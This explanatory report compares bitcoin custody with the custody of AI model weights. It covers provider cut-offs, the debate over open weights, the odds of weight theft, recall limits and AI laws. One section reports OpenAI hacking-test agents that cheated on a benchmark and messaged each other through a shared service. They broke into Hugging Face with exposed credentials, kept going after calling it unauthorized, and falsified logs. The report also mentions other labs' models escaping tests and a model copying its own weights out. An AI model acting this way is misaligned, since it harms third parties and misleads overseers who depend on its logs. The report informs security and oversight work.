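If Maria's AI provider shuts down, she can probably buy a similar service from a competitor that afternoon, whereas no other exchange will replace bitcoin that her exchange loses. She would have no model to use until she switched, and she would lose any data she hadn't saved elsewhere. A business would also lose some of the work it had built around the model, such as instructions written for that model. The closest equivalent to lost bitcoin is a model that the provider customized for the business and kept on its own machines, because the customer usually can't download it.

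Suppose a company earns $10,000 a day from a feature that uses a hosted model, and the provider cuts it off for 19 days. Waiting for access to return costs $190,000. Moving to another provider costs $50,000 if it takes three days and $20,000 of extra work. If a second provider is already tested and ready, the switch might take an hour and cost about $400.

Renting Hyperstack's cluster to run Kimi K3 all year costs about $560,000. Based on cut-offs alone, the company would need about three cut-offs a year to make self-hosting cheaper than waiting, or eleven to make it cheaper than switching in three days. An organization would therefore need another reason to self-host, such as heavy use or data that must never leave the building.

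A second provider helps only if the same event doesn't cut off both. A US government order restricting foreign users could cover every American laboratory, so a German hospital would get little protection from having accounts with two of them. Public weights help even organizations that don't want to run a model themselves, because different companies can host the same model, and a customer who loses one host can move to another without changing models. The hospital could also keep a copy of the weights on a disk and rent hardware only in an emergency. But if thousands of organizations had the same emergency, they would compete to rent scarce chips.

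### Does hosting give a few companies too much power?

Besides these problems for the customer, advocates of public weights worry about society as a whole. If almost everyone gets AI from a few companies, those companies, and the governments that can give them orders, decide who may use it and for what. Blockchain Commons sees the June order as proof that an off switch exists.

The best-known statement of this argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according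 to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia published a second letter warning that blanket restrictions on open models could concentrate "power, dependence and vulnerability" in a few providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the same fear. He thinks that people frightened of AI escaping human control may give up too much liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*). But OpenAI keeps its own strongest models closed. Nvidia's interest is more obvious. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that wider use of good open models would mean selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*).

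Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement Anthropic published. He agrees that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he opposes banning them. But he says their developers can't easily add safeguards, monitor their use or withdraw them after release. He also doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too.

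The Fable episode gives some support to Amodei's point about safeguards. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that when Anthropic restored the model, it added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. Anthropic could do this for every user because it runs the model centrally, which is also why it could cut off everyone's access. Moonshot AI can't add a filter to copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

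Monitoring also creates risks for customers. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop misuse. This gives Anthropic a better chance of catching criminals, but a thief could steal a month of every customer's data, or a court could demand it.

Both arguments are mainly about whether public weights should exist, not whether a particular organization should run them. One more self-hosted model barely changes how much power the big laboratories have. The existence of a good downloadable model probably matters more, because a provider has to treat customers better if they can leave. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks restricting access may favor large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

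Self-hosting also spreads power less widely than its supporters suggest, because the organizations that gain independence from it are mostly those that already have money. *Conversations-32*, an essay by a seller of access to AI models, puts the price of a machine that runs a strong model smoothly at about $250,000. Over five years that is $50,000 a year, about 20 times the price of a top personal subscription.

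### What self-hosting still depends on

An organization that leaves its AI provider still needs chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, writes that even start-ups that specialize in running models struggle to get enough chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so many. Nvidia isn't the only possible supplier. The Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Chips an organization already owns will keep working whatever happens to the supplier, but an organization that rents chips can lose access to them.

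Running a model in-house also depends on somebody continuing to release good weights. Training a frontier-class model is far too expensive for most organizations, and the few companies that give such models away can stop. Meta, long the company most identified with open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026. Lambert expects Nvidia's generous funding of open models to end now that Huang has resigned. An organization can keep using the weights it already has, but they will fall further behind newer models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last good release, its users would go from about three months behind the frontier to about fifteen within a year.

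Governments can restrict downloaded models as well. In July 2026, the White House reportedly considered making American companies that use Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Under a rule like that, a bank that had downloaded Kimi would still have it, but the bank's lawyers might have it removed. American organizations could then switch to a downloadable American model, though it would be further behind the frontier than Kimi.

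An owner depends less on outside suppliers for updates, because it decides when to install them. The owner can keep the same weights for years but has to update the software that runs them to stay safe, as the Ollama flaw showed. New weights also come from outside, often from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's AI agents broke into in July 2026.

Customers with licensed weights remain the most dependent. They have to buy the hardware and guard the model, but still need the provider's permission to use it and updates to improve it. If the provider went bankrupt, the model might keep running for a while, but the customer's right to use it would depend on the contract and perhaps on a judge's ruling.

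## Where does the comparison between coins and model weights break down?

Bitcoin custody protects an owner's exclusive ability to spend a coin. Model weights are a file that any number of people can use at once, and a running model can take actions nobody asked for. Some lessons from crypto custody therefore reverse for a secret model, and others don't apply to a model anyone can download.

### A stolen model doesn't go missing

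When thieves emptied Binance's wallets, a public ledger recorded the coins leaving its addresses. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the model keeps working and the owner finds out only by catching the copying in progress or finding the copy later. In Eyal's terms, the weights are leaked rather than stolen, because the owner and the thief both have them. Weights can stay leaked for years, but a private key usually doesn't stay leaked for long, because the thief has to spend the coins before the owner moves them.

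A clean record is hard to interpret for weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but the record would look the same if a few careful spies had succeeded. If an exchange had a similar record, customers could check that the coins were still there.

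People with legitimate access have leaked models. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta announced it would share the model with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came to light because the leakers published the files.

Their size gives weights one advantage over keys. A private key is 32 bytes, and a thief can photograph a seed phrase in a second. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes, nearly 50 billion times as much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) says that this size helps defenders, as does the predictability of a language model's normal output. The thief's main advantage is that a popular model sends out a lot of legitimate traffic, in which stolen weights can be hidden.

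*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a thief who has to upload slowly to avoid notice, and assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Slowing the thief down is therefore useful. If a server could send out only one megabyte per second, copying a file the size of K3 would take 18 days, but the server could still send about 250,000 tokens of text per second. By contrast, the Binance thieves took most of the money in 20 minutes, and would have kept whatever they had taken if interrupted. A traffic limit also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a disk and taking it away.

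### What is the copy worth?

*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the thief still has to pay for computing, which could cost more than training did if the thief runs the model on a large scale.

Both can be right, depending on the thief. At Hyperstack's prices, running a model of K3's size costs about $560,000 a year, and a coin thief has no comparable expense. That cost would deter most burglars, but a government or a rival company would find it cheap compared with developing a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues say costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

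Stolen weights also lose value faster than coins. If downloadable models stay only months behind the best closed ones, then within a year of a theft anyone can download a model about as good as the stolen one. A provider would then need to keep each model secret only for months. But a hospital whose private weights have memorized patients' records needs to protect those weights for much longer, because the records stay sensitive.

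Providers can also encrypt the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format in which a copied file won't load properly without a key. Its intended users include organizations that adapt public weights with confidential medical, legal or financial data. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. *LoREnc* (2026), another encryption scheme, notes that whoever controls a machine can inspect its memory. It assumes that special hardware protects the decryption key, and it excludes attacks that leak the key or measure the hardware.

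Encrypting a model makes it more like a bitcoin in one respect, because the secret to protect becomes a small key instead of a huge file. A customer with licensed weights already has the encrypted file, so a dishonest employee there needs only the key, and the weights' size no longer makes theft harder.

### Losing the only copy

The loss of a private key is permanent, but an organization that loses public model weights to a disk failure can download them again. Bengio and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which would make it harder to find, but an organization can guard against this by keeping a spare copy. Unlike a second copy of a seed phrase, the spare adds no risk of theft.

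Lost keys made up more than half of self-custody's estimated losses in 2025. Self-hosting public weights carries no equivalent risk, which is a point in its favor.

Each backup of private weights, like each backup of a key, is another target for thieves. An organization can sometimes keep fewer copies of the weights by saving its training data and settings, then repeating the training if the weights are lost. This might be cheap for a downloaded model with some extra training on internal files, although the result would not be exactly the same model. For a frontier model, it would take months and a great deal of money.

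Licensed weights are somewhere in between. The provider has the original, so a company that loses its copy to a failed disk can replace it as long as the provider is willing and able to send another.

### One leak is enough

The largest difference concerns what happens when many people hold the same thing. Suppose a provider licenses its secret model to N customers, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

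1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 sites hold the weights and each has an independent 1% risk of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only one site holds them, the chance is just 5% even when that site is five times as likely to leak as each of the hundred.

| Number of sites | 0.1% risk at each | 1% risk at each | 5% risk at each |
|---|---|---|---|
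| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The chance of at least one failure is the same for 100 bitcoin owners as for 100 sites that each hold a copy of a secret model, but each owner's loss affects only a hundredth of the coins. The first leak from any site gives away the whole model, and good security at the other 99 can't make up for it.

For 100 sites to match the single site's 5% risk of a leak, each would need a risk of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Few customers are likely to be a hundred times as secure as the company that built the model. Licensing also adds to the provider's own risk, because the provider normally keeps running the model. If the provider's data centers have a combined 5% chance of a leak and each of 100 customers has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 65%.

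The customers won't all be equally careful either, and a thief can look for the least careful one. If 99 of them each have a 0.1% risk of a leak and one has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and that one customer accounts for more than half of it.

Shared flaws make a total loss more likely for coins, but they make a leak of model weights less likely. Suppose each of the 100 sites still has a 1% risk, but all of it comes from a single flaw that would expose every site at once. The chance of a leak is then 1% instead of 63%, and leaking all 100 copies is no worse than leaking one. A provider should therefore install the same well-tested equipment everywhere instead of letting each customer choose its own, if the shared equipment is better than what the customers would have picked.

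The percentages here are illustrative because nobody has measured p for any real site, but there are reasons to think it isn't tiny. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI laboratory would need two to three years to defend itself against highly sophisticated attackers. It estimates that defending against governments with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. A law firm or a hospital that installs licensed weights is unlikely to reach either level of security sooner.

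Hosting has a similar problem. *CloakLM* notes that companies run models for customers on rented chips, in shared data centers and in many places around the world. A hosted model may therefore be at ten sites rather than one, though the provider chooses the sites and can close any that look insecure.

So the formula counts heavily against installing a provider's newest secret model at many customers' sites. It counts less against licensing an older model that is only slightly better than downloadable ones, because a leak would give away little. A provider could license last year's model to customers who need to keep their data in the building.

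The formula gives no reason to avoid running public weights. Everyone can already get Kimi K3.1 Pro, so another installation doesn't make it any more available. Each site puts its own data, credentials, computing time and model permissions at risk, so the losses add up the way coin losses do. If 100 hospitals each run their own copy, a break-in at one exposes only that hospital's records.

The number of places where a leak of private weights would matter depends on whose loss we are counting. Two banks that each trained a model on their own files have separate secrets, so a theft from one doesn't expose the other. Each bank can therefore count only the places that keep a copy of its own weights, including backups. But a government worried about a dangerous capability cares whether any laboratory that has it suffers a leak. If five laboratories each had an independent 5% risk, the chance of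 at least one leak would be about 23%.

### When somebody else gets hurt

Coin theft mainly hurts the owner, though stolen money can also pay for things that harm others, such as North Korea's weapons. The harm from a stolen or hijacked model can fall mostly on strangers. Bengio and colleagues warn that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable closed models and wouldn't face the legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful.

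An owner who bears only part of the loss from a break-in has less reason to prevent one. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how much AI to use (A) and how much to spend on protecting it (d). In the model, the chance of a breach is A/(A + d). Using more AI raises that chance because it gives attackers more to target. Spending more on security lowers it, but each extra dollar helps less than the last.

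Suppose A is $1 million and a breach would cost the company $100 million. The company wants to minimize its expected loss plus its security spending, in millions:

100 × 1/(1 + d) + d

The total is lowest at d = 9, where the company spends $9 million and has a 10% chance of a breach. Suppose the same breach would also cost outsiders $300 million. Counting everyone's losses, the best choice is to spend $19 million, which cuts the chance to 5%. The company has no financial reason to spend the extra $10 million, because doing so would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 million.

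In this model, if society's loss is k times the company's, the company accepts a breach risk √k times too high. It also uses more AI than it would if it had to pay for all the damage. The exact numbers depend on a formula Choi assumed rather than measured, but under most reasonable assumptions the company would still take too much risk and use too much AI. A company that expects lawsuits or fines would bear more of the cost and so have more reason to be careful.

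Gekker and colleagues make the same argument about laboratories. Each further layer of protection costs much more, while many of the benefits go to the rest of society, so they want governments to share the cost. Several people who wrote the paper work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

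Crypto has a version of this problem too, because exchanges guard other people's coins. When FTX failed, its customers lost billions. Good incentives make people try harder, but people who try hard can still miss a bug. Those who hold their own keys have the best incentives, since they bear the whole loss, and thousands of them still bought flawed Coldcard hardware wallets.

A customer that licenses secret weights from a provider probably has the worst incentives to protect them. If the weights leak, the provider loses its secret and strangers may suffer from the misuse, while the customer still has a working model. A contract can make the customer liable for some of the loss, but a hospital can't pay hundreds of millions of dollars. With public weights, the outsiders most at risk are usually the people in the organization's files, such as its patients, because a criminal who only wants to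 misuse the model can simply download it.

### A model can attack someone by itself

A bitcoin in cold storage does nothing until somebody signs a payment, but an AI model can do harm without being stolen. In July 2026, AI models broke into another company while their owner was testing them.

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In each task, a model must break into a piece of flawed software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI weakened the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It ran each agent, a copy of a model working through a task step by step, on an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some tasks turned out to be impossible.

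Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They could all install software from one shared internal service, and on July 8 some started using it to leave one another messages. They also used it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most didn't take part.

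The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test online and expected the grading program to check how they got each flag, so they tried to learn how the program worked. On July 10, one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part before they lost access on July 13. OpenAI's version of the grading program didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

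Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. When it announced the attack on July 16, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. OpenAI also found that they had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

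OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the answers. After going through about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, METR concluded that learning about the grading mattered more to them. METR's three investigators had only six days and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so some details may be wrong. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that no person told them to attack Hugging Face.

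Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning, before continuing. Others refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

Some agents also disguised what they were doing. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one that ran, or had altered the result. The cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger ones. Bitcoin owners can rely on the ledger partly because coins can't edit it, but the owner of an AI agent can't assume that the agent hasn't edited a log it can access.

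Better protection of the weights would not have prevented any of this, because the weights never had to leave OpenAI. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats harm from models inside a company separately from theft of the weights. It also considers a case that combines the two, in which a model tries to copy its own weights out of the company. A custodian of coins has to guard against dishonest employees but does not face this risk, because coins cannot act on their own.

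### Would it happen in an ordinary company?

OpenAI's test was unusual because it combined a very capable internal model, weakened safeguards, and instructions to hack something that in some cases could not be hacked. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran in the normal ChatGPT set-up. OpenAI also estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running on this test. A hospital using a model to draft letters is in a much safer position.

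OpenAI isn't the only company to report such a case. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Anthropic models that also escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Meta disclosed that its most advanced model for coding and agent tasks had entered another company's systems and made changes there, according to *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. Nobody has published how many test runs went without trouble, so we can't calculate how often this happens.

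The known cases come from the laboratories, which have the strongest models and test them hardest. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If downloadable models remain six or seven months behind in computer security, that could happen in early 2027, or somewhat later because the main model in the attack was never released. An organization that runs such a model will have to supply its own monitoring. It also can't count on the original safeguards if the weights are public, since whoever adapted its copy may have removed them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for building safety into the weights themselves instead of relying only on measures added after release.

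When a customer runs licensed weights on a machine with no internet connection, the provider can't monitor the model, but the model can't reach strangers' computers. It could still damage systems on the customer's internal network. A lab with private weights has the best chance of knowing how its model behaves, but as OpenAI's case shows, it may also run the most dangerous tests on that model.

How much harm a model can do depends largely on what its owner lets it reach. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed and only 22% applied access rules consistently. This is a more direct warning for an ordinary company than the Hugging Face attack, because an agent with too much access can cause damage by mistake.

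Running many copies of one model also creates a risk of correlated failure. If a hundred companies use the same weights, their copies share much the same tendencies, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to the others. Spreading the model among more owners doesn't change that, though differences in the owners' instructions and permissions might.

The attack also provided one of the best arguments for self-hosting. When Hugging Face asked hosted frontier models to analyze the intruders' commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face's business is sharing such models, so it has an interest in telling this story,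 but it needed the analysis that day and couldn't get it from the hosted models. OpenAI gave it access to a program for trusted defenders only after the attack.

### What still carries over from crypto

The comparison works much better for what surrounds a model, such as access tokens, than for the model itself. Like a private key, an access token is a small secret that works for anyone who has a copy, although the token's issuer can cancel it. The OpenAI agents started at Hugging Face with tokens that people had left in public view. An organization running Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't need to hide the weights, but it has to guard every token on the same server.

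Requests to a model also resemble requests for a signature. The Binance thieves didn't need a private key because they could get Binance's software to sign for them. Likewise, an intruder who can send instructions to a company's model may be able to use everything the model has permission to use without copying the weights.

Shared software is also a danger in both fields. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another, but they could all access the same installation service. Ronin's nine validators had a similar weakness, because thieves could reach enough of them through one company's network.

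## Can the damage be stopped or repaired, and who pays?

Thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance on October 29, 2026, but the companies that issued some of the stolen tokens soon froze about 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover the rest. A stolen or misused AI model is harder to stop, and the main laws on powerful models mostly apply to the companies that train them.

### Tokens with an off switch

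Much of what Binance lost was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem for a dollar each. The issuer can block any address that holds them, much as a bank freezes an account. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them.

*How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that an outside researcher, Taylor Monahan of the security group SEAL, raised the alarm by contacting the issuer Tether 14 minutes after the largest transfer. Tether froze $971 million at 21:01 UTC, and its rival Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to TRM Labs figures in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Together they froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the largest transfer, though Chainalysis dates the first freezes about ten minutes later. More freezes followed, and Binance put the total at about $2.85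 billion on November 3.

The thieves had expected this. According to Chainalysis, they moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet set up to swap them for coins that nobody could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes, they swapped $325 million for ether worth $285 million, accepting a 12% loss to avoid a freeze.

Novaknown's figures suggest that the issuers acted fast enough to freeze most of the money they could. They froze about $2.7 billion of dollar tokens, roughly four-fifths of the freezable total. The thieves sold, borrowed against or deposited elsewhere the other $730 million or so before anyone froze it. After the Bybit theft, which was almost all ether, companies froze only about 3% of the total. The share that companies could stop seems to have depended mostly on which coins the exchange held.

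A few networks also have people who can intervene. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has an emergency committee, which moved about $30 million out of the thieves' wallet without their signature. In 2022, a hacker extracted about $572 million of the coin used on BNB Chain, a network closely tied to Binance. The operators suspended the network, and Forkast reported that the hacker got away with only about $100 million. Nobody has that power over Bitcoin, so no one could intervene for the owners of the flawed Coldcards.

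In each case, a company or committee controlled the money that was rescued. This complicates the slogan "not your keys, not your coins". Someone who keeps Tether's tokens in a personal wallet holds the only key, but Tether can still freeze the balance.

### Who decides what to freeze?

Tether and Circle hold most of that power. Their main tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*. Critics say Tether has no consistent policy, because it has let some suspect tokens go and held others indefinitely. Circle used to wait for a court order, which could arrive too late to matter.

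Earlier in 2026, thieves took about $290 million from the crypto platform Drift, and many customers blamed Circle for watching without freezing any of it. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, reportedly said that freezing funds at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary" for a private company (Fortune (2026)). About six months later, Circle froze the Binance money within the hour, after requests from Binance and the US government. An ordinary person who loses $9,000 to a phishing attack probably can't get that kind of response.

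Quick freezes can also lock innocent people's funds. In *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, Daodu (2026) points out that not every wallet the issuers targeted belonged to the hackers, and warns that anyone who receives tainted funds could have their wallet frozen too. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether had charged them a fee to get their tokens back.

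Freezing money doesn't return it, either. As of November 22, Binance hadn't confirmed how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, visible on the public ledgers but movable only by the thieves. That was close to the $2.4 billion that TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) counted at the start.

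### Binance could afford it

Binance said it would cover the losses itself. Customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion by November 2, though withdrawals were stabilizing, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026).

Withdrawals alone don't hurt an exchange that holds every coin it owes, because each one reduces its coins and its debts equally, but they do expose an exchange that is short of coins, as FTX was. The theft left Binance up to $6.34 billion short, and it had to cover the gap with its own money. If Binance recovers all the frozen tokens, its final loss will be about $3.5 billion.

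Some customers lost money anyway. Novaknown reports that people who had borrowed to trade couldn't add funds while Binance had deposits suspended, so the exchange closed their positions at a loss. It also notes that customers had only the company's pledge, not a deposit guarantee. Binance could honor the pledge because it is the world's largest exchange and very profitable. Mt. Gox had also been the largest exchange, but its customers waited ten years for a partial repayment in coins.

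### Nobody can recall a file

An AI provider has better controls over a hosted model than Tether has over its tokens. It can close one customer's account, add a filter for everyone or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can't take back answers the model has already given, and a banned customer may return under another name.

These controls disappear once someone else has a copy of the weights.

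| What someone is misusing | Who can stop it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider, within minutes | Answers already given |
| Licensed weights | The provider, if the machine needs its approval to keep running | A machine that works offline without renewed approval |
| Public weights | Nobody, though websites can remove the download | Every existing copy |
| Stolen weights | Nobody, unless investigators find the copy | Copies they don't find |

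The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the model's weights are public, such an order could stop official downloads and warn law-abiding companies to stop using the model, but little else. A carmaker can recall a car because it knows roughly who bought one and the owner wants it fixed. The developer of a public model usually doesn't know who has a copy, and a criminal has no reason to return or delete one.

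Developers can try to build safeguards into the weights before releasing them. But research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that people who have the weights can remove these safeguards, although some newer ones last longer.

Stolen weights are also harder to trace than stolen bitcoin, because no public ledger records where a copied file goes.

The nearest equivalent to a freeze would be cutting off the thief's access to hardware. Many people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent the chips, and a rental company could shut down a thief's machines much as Tether blocked addresses. But the company would have to know what the customer was running, and it couldn't stop a government or company that owns its chips. Small models can run on a gaming PC, so this could work only for the largest ones.

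Some harm can't be repaired with money. Binance could replace lost bitcoin by buying more, because one bitcoin is as good as another. A hospital whose model leaks patients' records can pay compensation, but it can't make the records secret again.

### Cheap models in criminal hands

Criminals already use models that nobody can withdraw. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are using automated tools originally designed for security testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC says costs have fallen largely because these tools are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

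The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. Providers can close the accounts involved when they find them, so hosting gives defenders an extra chance to intervene, but it clearly doesn't keep criminals out. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks used public models and how many used resold access, so its finding can't show how much difference removing either would make.

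The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns this could change. It said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

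That finding is encouraging for organizations that do the basics well, but many don't, as the thousands of open Ollama servers show. It also covers only the attacks the NCSC knows about, and attacks by quiet, skilled people are the least likely to be known. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) took a more urgent tone, telling all organizations that progress in frontier AI had changed their risks. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised putting fewer systems on the internet and installing fixes within hours, which conflicts with Wiz's suggestion of waiting a day.

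### What governments require of custodians

In January 2018, thieves stole about $530 million worth of the cryptocurrency NEM from the Japanese exchange Coincheck, which had kept the coins in a hot wallet without multi-signature protection. Coincheck repaid about 260,000 customers in yen from its own funds, but Japan didn't want to depend on the next hacked exchange being able to do the same.

Under rules in force since May 2020, Japanese exchanges must keep at least 95% of customers' coins in cold storage. They must match any customer coins in hot wallets with an equal amount of their own coins of the same kind, held offline. If an exchange fails, customers have first claim on both their own coins and this reserve. An exchange with $1 billion of customers' coins, $50 million of them in hot wallets, therefore needs a $50 million reserve, which can replace the customers' coins if thieves empty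 the hot wallets.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, whose last transition period ended in July 2026, requires custodians to keep customers' coins legally separate from their own, so that the company's creditors can't claim them. A custodian is also liable for coins lost through its own fault, up to their market value at the time of the loss. If the price rises before customers are paid, they therefore miss out on the increase, as FTX's customers did.

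A custodian also needs money to meet that liability. The EU requires a company that only provides custody to have at least €125,000, or a quarter of the previous year's fixed costs if that is more. Insurance can count toward this minimum. The minimum might pay for an orderly wind-down of a small company, but it wouldn't replace the contents of a large wallet.

New York has licensed crypto companies since 2015. Licensed companies must hold every coin they owe, can't lend or use customers' coins without instructions, and must provide a bond or trust account to protect customers. The state's guidance since 2023 also requires that customers remain the real owners of coins in custody. That rule would have settled in advance who owned the coins at Celsius, which its customers had to argue in court.

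### Do custody rules reduce losses?

The best evidence comes from FTX, whose Japanese branch failed with the rest of the group in November 2022. FTX Japan had kept customers' assets separate from its own, and it let customers start withdrawing their actual coins in February 2023. Customers of the main exchange waited until 2025 for payments based on November 2022 prices. Both exchanges had the same owner, and their customers lost access at the same time, so Japanese law is a plausible reason for the difference. But this is a single case, and FTX Japan had been a separate exchange before FTX bought it, which may have helped.

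The evidence on theft is much weaker. In the two and a half years before the 2020 rules, thieves took around $620 million from three Japanese exchanges, most of it from Coincheck. In the four and a half years afterward, two large thefts cost around $400 million, most of it from DMM Bitcoin. The yearly average fell by more than half, but one more theft like Coincheck's would have erased most of that improvement. The DMM hackers appear to have altered a genuine payment request, and requiring exchanges to keep keys offline doesn't prevent that. DMM's customers kept their balances because companies in the same group paid for replacement coins.

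New York's record is hard to interpret for a different reason. FTX never had a license there, so its collapse doesn't count against the state's rules. But a company has to be fairly well run to get a license, and such companies might have been safe without the rules.

Custody rules also don't protect customers who agree to lend out their coins. Gemini, a licensed New York company, ran a program called Earn that passed customers' coins to an outside lender. The lender froze withdrawals in November 2022, and customers waited about 18 months to get most of their coins back.

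Overall, the rules seem better at protecting customers when a company fails than at stopping thieves. This protection is still valuable because insolvency and insider theft have probably cost customers more than outside hackers have.

### Who do the AI laws cover?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they protect unreleased weights. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

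New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The office that will oversee these developers is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also licenses crypto custodians.

Neither law covers a hospital just because it runs Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training the model further on the hospital's own files almost certainly wouldn't change that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. With 104 billion active weights and a billion tokens of hospital records, that comes to

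6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

This is about 160,000 times below California's threshold.

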